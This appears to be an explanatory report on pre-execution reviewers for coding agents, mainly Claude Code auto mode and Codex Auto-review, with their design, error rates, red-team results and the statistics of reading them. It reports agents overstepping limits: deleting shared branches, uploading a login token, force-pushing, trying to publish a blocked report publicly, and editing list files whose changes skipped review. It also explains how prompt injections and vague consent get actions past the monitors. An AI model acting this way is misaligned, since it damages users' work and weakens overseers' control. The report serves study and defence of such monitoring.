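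Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's analyses of an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand with published analyses by experts. When they asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some unsafe control actions that the published analyses had not listed but missed others that they had. When they prompted it one step at a time, it found everything in the published analyses and more. The fullest lists came from sessions in which experts studied each answer before asking the next question, so those experts presumably contributed to the results. The published analyses may also have been in ChatGPT's training data.

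Across 38 control actions in the electricity system, a prompt built around the STPA categories raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct items per control action than a general-purpose prompt template. A developer who wants fewer wrong items will therefore tend to get a shorter list.

The best coverage figures come from a related security practice, threat modelling, in which analysts list the ways an attacker could abuse a design. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool, built on GPT-5, on two applications whose makers had deliberately included security flaws. They gave the tool only diagrams and descriptions, and an expert judged whether any threat it listed described each known flaw. At its best, the tool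 covered 65 of 70 flaws. A Microsoft tool that works from a fixed library of threats covered 39 and missed all ten flaws in one application's AI customer support.

That result shows that an LLM can infer many real weaknesses from a design alone, including weaknesses in AI components, but not how much of the list was useful. A step in the tool removed threats that the model appeared to have made up, and Adamov and colleagues counted everything else as valid because they reasoned that the number of valid threats has no upper limit. A tool could therefore score very well on this measure by listing every attack in a security textbook.

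*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports less favourable results. It tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats that were missing from the reference data, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work. *ACSE-Eval* (2025) provides expert threat models for 100 cloud designs, which should allow larger comparisons.

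The evidence for agent workflows is thin. Brakes, water heaters and web applications differ from an agent that chooses its own next step. Doshi and colleagues do analyse an agent, but they present a demonstration without an expert's list to compare it with. It is reasonable to expect a current model to find many of the standard hazards in an invoice workflow, but there is little basis for estimating what percentage it would find.

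### Getting the same list twice

A tool may produce different lists of risks when it is given the same workflow description twice. The clearest figures come from code scanning, where *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) had LLMs search the same code for security flaws five times. The LLMs found 158 flaws that Snyk's own scanner also reports, and 134 of these (85%) appeared in all five runs. They also reported 161 items that the scanner doesn't, of which only 22 appeared in every run and 80 appeared just once. Snyk sells the scanner, and some of the 161 items may be real flaws that the scanner misses.

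If the same holds for workflow reviews, an item that appears repeatedly deserves more attention than one that appears once, but discarding the rest would be unwise. On the larger of their two applications, Adamov and colleagues covered 54 of 63 flaws with their best single configuration and 58 when they merged the lists from two configurations.

Two models' lists of unsafe control actions can also look more different than they are. The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built listed 45 to 183 of these actions per system in tests with models from five vendors. When it compared two lists by their labels, it could report total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controller. Matching entries by meaning instead of shared words raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points, although the researchers treat the higher figure as an upper bound. They also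 report that an apparent jump to full coverage in an earlier experiment disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

### Why omissions are hard to count

After a workflow fails, an investigator looks for the cause in the trace's finite list of steps. Before a run, nobody has a complete list of the ways the workflow could fail, so nobody can calculate a tool's recall.

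Researchers can use an expert's list as a substitute, but Adamov and colleagues point out that experts miss things and disagree. If a model finds a real hazard that the expert missed, the comparison counts it as a false alarm. Deliberately flawed applications avoid that problem, but they test only for flaws that someone already knew how to build. Real failures would be the best test, but *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that few become public because companies worry about their reputations.

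Precision is no easier to establish. A warning such as "A supplier may split a large bill to stay under the limit" is plausible, and reading the design can't prove it wrong. Even if no supplier has done this after a year, the company may have been lucky.

A long list can therefore reassure people for the wrong reasons. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared engineering documents written by LLMs with documents written by experts. The two sets scored as very close on a statistical measure of textual similarity, but manual comparison showed that the LLM documents fixed requirements too early, gave unsupported estimates, and included too much detail. A manager who receives forty well-written hazards for the invoice agent may conclude that the review was thorough. But if a former employee can still edit the supplier database and the description doesn't mention it, that hazard will probably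 not be among the forty. People also tend to over-rely on machine advice, which makes this worse.

### A list as a prompt for people

Defenders of these tools usually argue that the list of risks doesn't have to be complete or even accurate if a person judges each item. The list should then be compared with what that person would have thought of alone, which may be very little. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who build prototypes by writing prompts for LLMs. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered possible harms while prototyping.

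Farsight is a tool that appears next to the window where a developer writes a prompt. It shows news reports of related AI incidents and uses an LLM to suggest how people might use the application, whom this could affect and what harm might follow. The developer can edit, delete or add to the suggestions.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees. Each participant first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then examined a different application with Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide, with 14 people in each group. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. People who had used Farsight found 2.4 more harms than in the first round, and those who had used the simpler version found 3.0 more. The group with the written guide did not improve.

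Seven raters with experience in the field judged the extra harms to be no more likely or severe than the ones people had found before. But the raters barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. When three of them scored how likely a wrong summary was to damage a journalist's reputation, they gave it 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality. All the participants worked at one company. They took the final test immediately after using the tool, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

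People did change how they searched. At the start, most thought about how the model could go wrong. Afterwards, more began with who would use the application and for what, and Farsight users were more likely to consider people who never use it. One odd suggestion was that scammers might use a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants dismissed this as unrealistic, but others said such ideas helped them think beyond the obvious uses.

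Judging each item takes effort, though, and people may stop doing it. Some participants felt overwhelmed by harms they could do nothing about, and Wang and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people see so many warnings they can't act on that they begin to ignore them all. The study also doesn't show that anyone built a safer application. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) proposes a more direct test, in which practitioners would judge security threats with and without LLM advice. It describes a pilot with 41 students but gives no results on whether the advice helps.

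For the invoice agent, such a list is probably most useful as a set of questions. The accountant can ask the bank whether it rejects duplicate payments, count last year's fraudulent emails, and find out whether anyone really phones suppliers about new bank details. The answers would fill in the last column of the failure table and might reveal a hazard that nothing in the description suggested.

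## Reviewing an agent's actions before they are carried out

A design review can warn that the invoice agent might pay a fraudster, but it can't stop the payment. To do that, a reviewer model has to judge each action just before the agent carries it out.

The two best-documented reviewers of this kind are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. Both check coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. They can block a command before it runs, and a command they approve usually runs without anyone reading it. Both companies built them partly because people who have to approve every command tend to stop reading the requests or turn the prompts off.

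Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. Claude deleted shared branches (separate lines of work on a program) after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. In each case, Claude was doing an assigned task but went further than the person who assigned it intended. Anthropic calls such actions *overeager*.

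### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It sorts every action into one of three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, are on a fixed allowlist and run without review. Users can add rules of their own, for example to always allow the command that runs the tests. Auto mode suspends any rule so broad that it would allow almost any code to run.
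2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. They make up most of routine coding, and programmers can inspect and undo them through version control, which keeps the earlier versions of each file.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a separate call to a Claude model that decides whether to block the action. This tier includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

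The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer without reasoning and is instructed to block the action when in doubt. If the first stage allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so auto mode spends time on reasoning only in doubtful cases.

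This invented session shows where each action would go when a programmer at the company with the invoice agent asks Claude Code to "fix the duplicate-payment bug and clean up the test data".

| Action | What auto mode does |
|---|---|
| Search the code for the function that pays invoices | Allows it, because searching is on the allowlist |
| Rewrite that function | Allows it, because the file is inside the project |
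| Download a sample invoice from the company's own website | Sends it to the classifier, whose first stage allows it |
| Delete every table with "test" in its name from a shared database | Sends it to the classifier, whose first stage flags it and whose second stage blocks it |

The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, in four groups. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security, trusting code or services that the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier checks these rules first, then looks for a listed exception, and then for the user's permission. Anything the agent chose to do by itself counts as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise. The classifier also has to judge an action by what it would do, however the command looks. If the agent writes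 a script and then runs it, the classifier has to examine the script's contents.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the results of those calls and everything the agent wrote in its own words.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. In the invented session, the agent might have written "these tables are only test data" before trying to delete them. That could be a guess, but a classifier that read it might treat it as fact. Tool results carry a different risk because they include web pages and files, where an attacker can hide instructions (*prompt injection*). Those instructions can't directly influence a classifier that never reads them.

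Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it received the agent's prose and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The disadvantage is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If a user asks Claude to cancel "my job" and the command names job abc123, the agent may have looked up the ID or made it up, and the job may belong to someone else. The evidence is in the tool results that auto mode has removed. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for better protection against injected instructions.

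The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. To succeed, a hidden instruction has to go undetected by the probe, change what the agent does, and produce an action that the classifier allows.

Claude Code can also hand part of a task to a second agent. The second agent receives its assignment where a user's request would normally be, so every assignment looks as if the user authorised it. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts. It also reviews that agent's actions at the end, but can then only attach a warning to the results.

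### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. In one case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

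After auto mode blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to a person. This limits an agent that keeps trying to reach the same bad result. After an occasional false alarm, the agent only has to try again, and repeated false alarms bring in a person who can correct the problem.

Programmers also run Claude Code with nobody there to answer, for example overnight. At launch, auto mode ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This is more convenient when the classifier is wrongly blocking routine commands, but it also gives an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful more attempts, and the classifier has to be right about each one.

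### Error rates at launch

Anthropic published figures for each stage in March 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier.

| | Good actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Bad actions missed (52 real overeager actions) | Bad actions missed (1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had correctly flagged. On the overeager actions, it raises the miss rate to about two and a half times the first stage's. A company that cared only about safety could use the first stage alone, but its programmers would face about twenty times as many wrongly blocked commands.

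The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's employees. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the calls reached the classifier. If many were file reads and project edits, which don't reach the classifier, the false-positive rate among the actions the classifier reviewed would be higher than 0.4%.

The researchers generated the exfiltration attempts, in which an agent tries to send private data out of the company, and disguised many of them. The 52 overeager actions are more realistic, because each comes from a session in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. But with only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

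Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number." It says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission prompts, but may be a step backwards for people who read every request carefully. It advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review of critical systems.

### Misreading consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and Claude tried to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history and can destroy other people's work. The classifier recognised the force-push but treated the request as permission for it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier extended that approval to the new one.

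The invoice agent could run into the same problem. An accountant who writes "please sort out the Ashdown invoice today" clearly wants the bill paid. But if Ashdown's latest email gives a new bank account, the accountant may not know about it, so the message can't be consent to send money there. A reviewer could correctly describe the payment as "money to an unconfirmed account" and still approve it because the accountant asked for the invoice to be paid.

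This is hard to fix because people rarely spell out everything they are willing to allow. If the classifier requires explicit permission for every detail, it will block a lot of work the user wanted. Anthropic tried to correct the error by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried made the classifier worse overall.

The rules have since become much more specific. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to lift a block now has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs another. Approval in the conversation is not supposed to work for some actions, including sending secrets outside the company, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. These rules address the error directly, but Anthropic's later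 tests did not repeat the measurement on real overeager actions, so it is unclear how much the rules help.

Users can also forbid actions. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block every push until the user lifts the ban, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that the reason no longer applies. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the message with the ban may disappear. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen. Ordinary software enforces that rule, so enforcement doesn't depend on the classifier's judgement or on what remains of the conversation.

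### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without approval. In the standard setup, it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. It must request approval for anything outside these limits, and Auto-review sends those requests to a second Codex agent instead of a person.

Trębacz and colleagues describe two advantages of using a separate reviewer. Training rewards the main agent for completing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval request as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. The review is also easier to test and improve when it runs as a separate call.

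OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes several differences from auto mode.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, searching and edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Goes to the reviewer | Most other actions | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results |
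| When the agent has to stop | After 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in a session | After 3 consecutive denials or 10 in the last 50 reviews within a turn |

The reviewer in Codex can also look up missing facts, although it rarely does. It could check who owns a job before letting Codex cancel it, which auto mode's classifier cannot do because it sees only the user's messages and tool calls. However, the reviewer reads text that the agent or an attacker may have written. The shorter input did better in Anthropic's experiments, but they used a different model on a different task, so they don't settle which design is better.

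Trębacz and colleagues use an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use to show how rarely Auto-review interrupts people. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the same work would have interrupted people 720 times.

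These counts say nothing about accuracy, because nobody reports how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful or how many of the 7 denied ones were fine. For that, OpenAI ran separate tests with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer:

- On requests that users had approved themselves, the reviewer agreed 99.1% of the time. If the users were right, it wrongly blocks just under 1% of good requests.
- On synthetic cases of overeagerness, its recall was 90.3%, so it missed 9.7%.
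- On synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, its recall was 99.3%.
- On the hard version of MonitoringBench, a collection of harmful agent runs, its recall was 96.1%. A run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any one of its actions, which is easier than catching a particular action.

The 99.3% recall covers only three categories of injection. When OpenAI included the others, such as deleting or tampering with data, recall dropped to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer let most of these cases through because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Even if they are right, the figure depends partly on how much damage OpenAI is willing to tolerate.

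OpenAI measured Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on cases it generated, while Anthropic measured auto mode's 17% on cases it collected from real sessions. Neither company has published results on the other's set, so the two rates are not enough to conclude that Auto-review misses fewer overeager actions than auto mode.

Auto-review also has to judge whether the user has consented to an action. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) explains that the reviewer may approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. If the reviewer denies an action the user wants, the user can approve one retry of exactly that action. The reviewer still checks the retry, and may deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

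The sandbox matters at least as much as the reviewer, because almost 93% of the actions in the sample never left it. Ordinary software enforces the sandbox's limits, so an agent can't get past them by persuasion. But the reviewer never checks actions inside the sandbox, where the folder Codex works in may contain valuable files. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that deliberately hid its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks innocent, and they don't present Auto-review as protection against such a model.

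### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The companies' own tests don't show how a reviewer performs when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on auto mode in April 2026, using 128 prompts about four maintenance tasks: cancelling computing jobs, deleting stored files, deleting branches and restarting services.

The prompts varied in how precisely they identified an item, whether they referred to one item or a whole range, and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. One version might name a job exactly, while another read only "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The simulated systems also contained items with very similar names that belonged to other people or were still in use. For every prompt, a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised Claude to change.

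Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus labeled each action as safe or unsafe under the rule. A person checked 50 labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would have changed the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

| Task | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 (53.1%) | 57 | 6 (10.5%) |
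| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 (92.9%) | 4 | 1 (25.0%) |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 (77.3%) | 10 | 2 (20.0%) |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 (75.0%) | 40 | 13 (32.5%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Ji and colleagues give two reasons why 81.0% is so much higher than Anthropic's 17%. One is that auto mode doesn't send edits to files inside the project to the classifier. Claude made 93 of the 253 changes through such edits, and all 51 unsafe edits went through. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for a task, it opened the file that listed the jobs or stored items and changed the list instead, but it was not trying to avoid review.

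The other reason is the choice of test cases. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it missed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Excluding the unreviewed edits therefore lowers the miss rate by only about 11 percentage points. Most of the gap from 17% remains, and Ji and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of the cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which Claude accidentally went too far, whereas the stress test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the classifier had to know exactly which items belonged to the user.

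The classifier was badly equipped to do that because it didn't receive the tool results, which usually contained the information about ownership. Ji and colleagues suggest that it relied on how sweeping a command looked. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the prompt named a single item and 77.6% when the prompt covered a wide range. Part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks, but the explanation fits the classifier's design, since a command to delete one branch looks routine to a reviewer that doesn't know the branch belongs to a colleague.

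The classifier was stricter on live systems than on test systems, but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% on test systems to 74.7% on live ones, while its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It seems to have responded more to words that signal a high-risk setting than to whether Claude had permission.

The benchmark makes auto mode look worse than it would in many workplaces. File deletion accounts for 84 of the 142 unsafe actions, and without that task the miss rate would be about 64%. In the simulation, editing a local file counts as deleting the stored item, whereas real storage is usually on another computer and would not change. The gap is more serious where project files control live systems, as at companies that keep server settings in code. The rule about permission is also strict. In one version of the prompts, the user asks Claude to deal with "the stale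 jobs" in a range, without saying "my", yet under the rule only the user's own jobs are authorised. A human reviewer might reasonably have read that request more broadly.

Even so, auto mode helped only slightly in this setting. When Ji and colleagues ran the same prompts with no permission checks, Claude completed 29.7% of the tasks safely. With auto mode, it completed 32.8% safely, a difference of four tasks out of 128. They ran each prompt only once, so chance could account for the difference.

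### Attacks by outside testers

Outside researchers have got harmful actions past both auto mode and Auto-review.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. According to Anthropic, the new classifier caught about half the attacks in the second set that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

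The second set is the better evidence, because Anthropic could have fixed the attacks in the first set one by one. If the old classifier also missed 12% of the second set, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. However, Anthropic doesn't report how the false-positive rate changed, so the new classifier may miss fewer attacks partly because it blocks more actions overall.

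Much of the improvement came from giving the classifier more information. It now receives information about whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code there, and whether a command would destroy unsaved work. Claude Code itself collects the facts about unsaved work instead of relying on the agent's account, which is a good way to make up for some of the information auto mode strips out. The stress test suggests that adding information about ownership would also be useful.

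Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists four questions that developers of such reviewers still face: what user authorisation means, when to step in, where information may safely go, and how much the reviewer should see. If an agent writes code that would leak a password, for example, a reviewer could step in immediately and block the edit, or wait until someone tries to run or publish the code. Blocking the edit causes more false alarms, because programmers often write risky code and correct it before using it, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch the problem. Apollo sells a monitoring product for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such work, but the same difficulties appear in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own accounts.

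Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Success meant that the agent did something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic published these success rates in August 2026:

| | No permission checks | With the automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
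| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Auto-review. The test can't show how well auto mode's classifier stops injections, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it, as the first column shows. The agent tested with Auto-review often followed the injected instructions, and attacks succeeded about 70% less often when Auto-review was on. Some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox, which is also absent when Codex runs without checks.

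Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so the attacks were new to all the tested models. It connected both agents to a browser in the same way and left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared, and that version may perform differently.

In a separate study, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (89%), far more than human testers did when shown the same commands. It still missed 11%, and clearly dangerous commands are presumably easier to judge than the ones in the stress test.

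### Changes since the March and April tests

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on three of its subscription plans. By 12 November, when the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) was checked against the current version, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Unattended runs still start in manual mode unless someone chooses another mode. On 22 October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps for subscribers on those plans.

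The classifier has also changed. According to Anthropic, it now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, though users can choose a different model. The review runs on Anthropic's servers in a growing share of sessions, and if the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. The classifier also reads the project's standing instructions to Claude. The March and April miss rates therefore describe an earlier version, and the current one may do better or worse.

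Auto mode still exempts edits inside the project from review, except edits to certain protected files. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares its own approval system with a recent version of auto mode, also notes that these edits skip the classifier. But auto mode now checks some of their effects later. If Claude edits a settings file so that a program would send a password to a new destination, the edit goes through, but the classifier is supposed to block the change when Claude tries to save it to the project's history or share it with others.

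OpenAI's April figures may also be out of date. The reviewer in those tests was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI planned to remove from Codex on 31 August for people who sign in through ChatGPT (OpenAI's release notes, 2026). The notes recommend GPT-5.6 Terra as a replacement for users' own work but don't name the model that now reviews their requests.

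## What an accuracy figure does and does not show

When Anthropic launched auto mode, its checker had a 17% miss rate on real overeager actions and a 0.4% false-positive rate on Anthropic employees' tool calls. A manager deciding whether to use such a checker also needs to know how many of its blocks will be justified and how many dangerous actions will get through in a month. Both depend on how often the agent attempts something dangerous, as well as on the two error rates.

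### From error rates to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

The numerator is the share of all actions that are dangerous and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all actions that are good but flagged. Epidemiologists use the same formula for medical tests, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out, and call the result the positive predictive value.

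The table applies the formula to 10,000 actions, with a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Both base rates are assumptions, since Anthropic's launch figures don't include one.

| | If 0.2% of actions are dangerous | If 5% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 20 | 500 |
| Caught | 16.6 | 415 |
| Missed | 3.4 | 85 |
| Good actions blocked | 39.9 | 38 |
| Precision | 29% | 92% |

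The checker is the same in both columns. With the safer agent, about seven blocks in ten are false alarms, and users may start to dismiss blocks. With the more dangerous agent, almost every block is correct, but 25 times as many dangerous actions get through. High precision can therefore result from a dangerous agent rather than a good checker.

The 0.4% false-positive rate is also less certain than it looks. It corresponds to about 40 blocked calls out of 10,000, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that those calls were harmless. If ten of them were dangerous, the rate would be 0.3%, and the precision in the first column would rise to 36%.

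*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how detectors of hijacked agents perform when attacks are rare. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, and assuming that 2% of runs are attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. The type of harmless run mattered as much as the base rate. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of those that were hard to tell from attacks. Two companies that face attacks equally often could therefore get very different precision from the same detector if their harmless runs differ.

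Some researchers now report precision at a stated base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical behaviour, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. It calls a monitor informative if the monitor catches at least 75% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that caught exactly 75% of bad cases could wrongly flag no more than about 3% of good cases and still meet both conditions. None of the tested models met both. The 8% comes from the rate of malicious user requests, and the paper acknowledges that models may misbehave at a different rate.

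### Small samples

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, is roughly 9% to 30% and includes every true rate reasonably compatible with that result. Across this interval, the precision in the first column of the table only varies between 26% and 31%, so the uncertainty makes little difference to someone who deals with the flags. It matters a lot to someone worried about misses, because the checker might let through anywhere from about 45 to about 150 of 500 dangerous actions. Narrowing the estimate to within five percentage points either way would take around 220 real dangerous actions, which are hard to collect.

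Many reports use a simpler interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this for small test sets, because the method relies on the central limit theorem, which assumes many independent cases. For nine misses in 52, the simple method gives 7% to 28%, which is only slightly off. For zero misses, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any chance of a miss.

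Repeated attempts can also make a sample look larger than it is. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt injections succeeded against auto mode, but they covered only 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. If the ten attempts at a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Anthropic may also have averaged several runs to get its first-stage miss rate of 6.6%, since 6.6% of the 52 actions tested isn't a whole number. Running the classifier again on the same 52 actions doesn't show how it would handle other actions.

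In Ji and colleagues' stress test, one prompt could lead to several actions, so they resampled whole prompts instead of single actions. Their interval for the 81.0% miss rate runs from 73.8% to 87.4%, so the sample is large enough to show that auto mode missed most unsafe actions in that test.

### How misses add up

If the miss rate is *m* and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of at least one miss in *k* dangerous actions is

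1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If misses are independent and the miss rate is 17%, the chance of missing at least one of ten dangerous actions is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. At the ends of the miss rate's confidence interval, the chance is 61% and 97%. If 0.2% of an agent's actions are dangerous, it will attempt about ten dangerous actions in 5,000, a total that a busy team could reach within weeks.

Real misses are probably not independent. Auto mode's classifier often misread a vague request as consent, so it might let through every action that follows from the same request. In the extreme case, where all ten actions are alike, the chance of at least one miss falls to 17%, but if one gets through, all ten do. The expected number of misses is 1.7 whether or not they are independent. A company that can recover from one bad action but not from ten should worry more about misses that occur together, even though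 incidents will be less frequent.

Retries also give an agent more chances to get past the classifier, because auto mode hands the decision to a person only after three blocks in a row. If an agent tried three different ways to reach the same harmful result, at least one would get through 43% of the time, again assuming the attempts are independent.

The same arithmetic can make a checker look better than it is. In OpenAI's test on MonitoringBench, a harmful run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any one of its actions. A reviewer that catches 80% of harmful actions would catch 96% of runs that contain two, if its chances of catching each were independent. That is useful if the first harmful action does little damage, but the reviewer may catch only the second, after the first has deleted the database. A company also cannot multiply the miss rates of two checkers to find how often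 both will miss a harmful action, because they may miss the same ones.

### Estimating the true failure rate from flags

The share of cases that a checker flags is not the share that are bad. In the earlier example of 1,000 payments, the reviewer flagged 6.5% and only 2% were bad. The *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for use in disease surveys, works back from one number to the other. If *s* is the share of cases flagged, then

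s = b·r + (1 − b)·f

and solving for the base rate gives

b = (s − f) / (r − f)

The invoice reviewer has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. When it flags 6.5% of payments, the corrected estimate of the share that are bad is b = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, which matches the true 2%. If it flags 8% the next month, the corrected estimate is 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. The estimated share of bad payments has doubled while the share flagged has risen by less than a quarter, so a manager who watched only the flags could easily miss the change.

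*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to LLM judges. It simulates a judge that correctly labels 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Confidence intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

The correction needs good values for *r* and *f*, which come from a calibration set of cases that both people and the model have judged. The method can fail in several ways.

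If the checker is barely better than chance, the denominator, r − f (known as Youden's J), is close to zero, and small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. If the checker flags good and bad cases equally often, J is zero and the flags contain no information about the base rate.

**The calibration set is too small.** When bad cases are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. If the company estimated its 5% rate from ten false alarms among 200 good payments, the 95% interval would run from 2.7% to 9.0%. The estimated share of bad payments would be 4.9% at the low end of that interval and negative at the high end. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant women and girls in a survey, 12 tested positive (5.3%), and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. But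 the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, so the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the corrected estimate.

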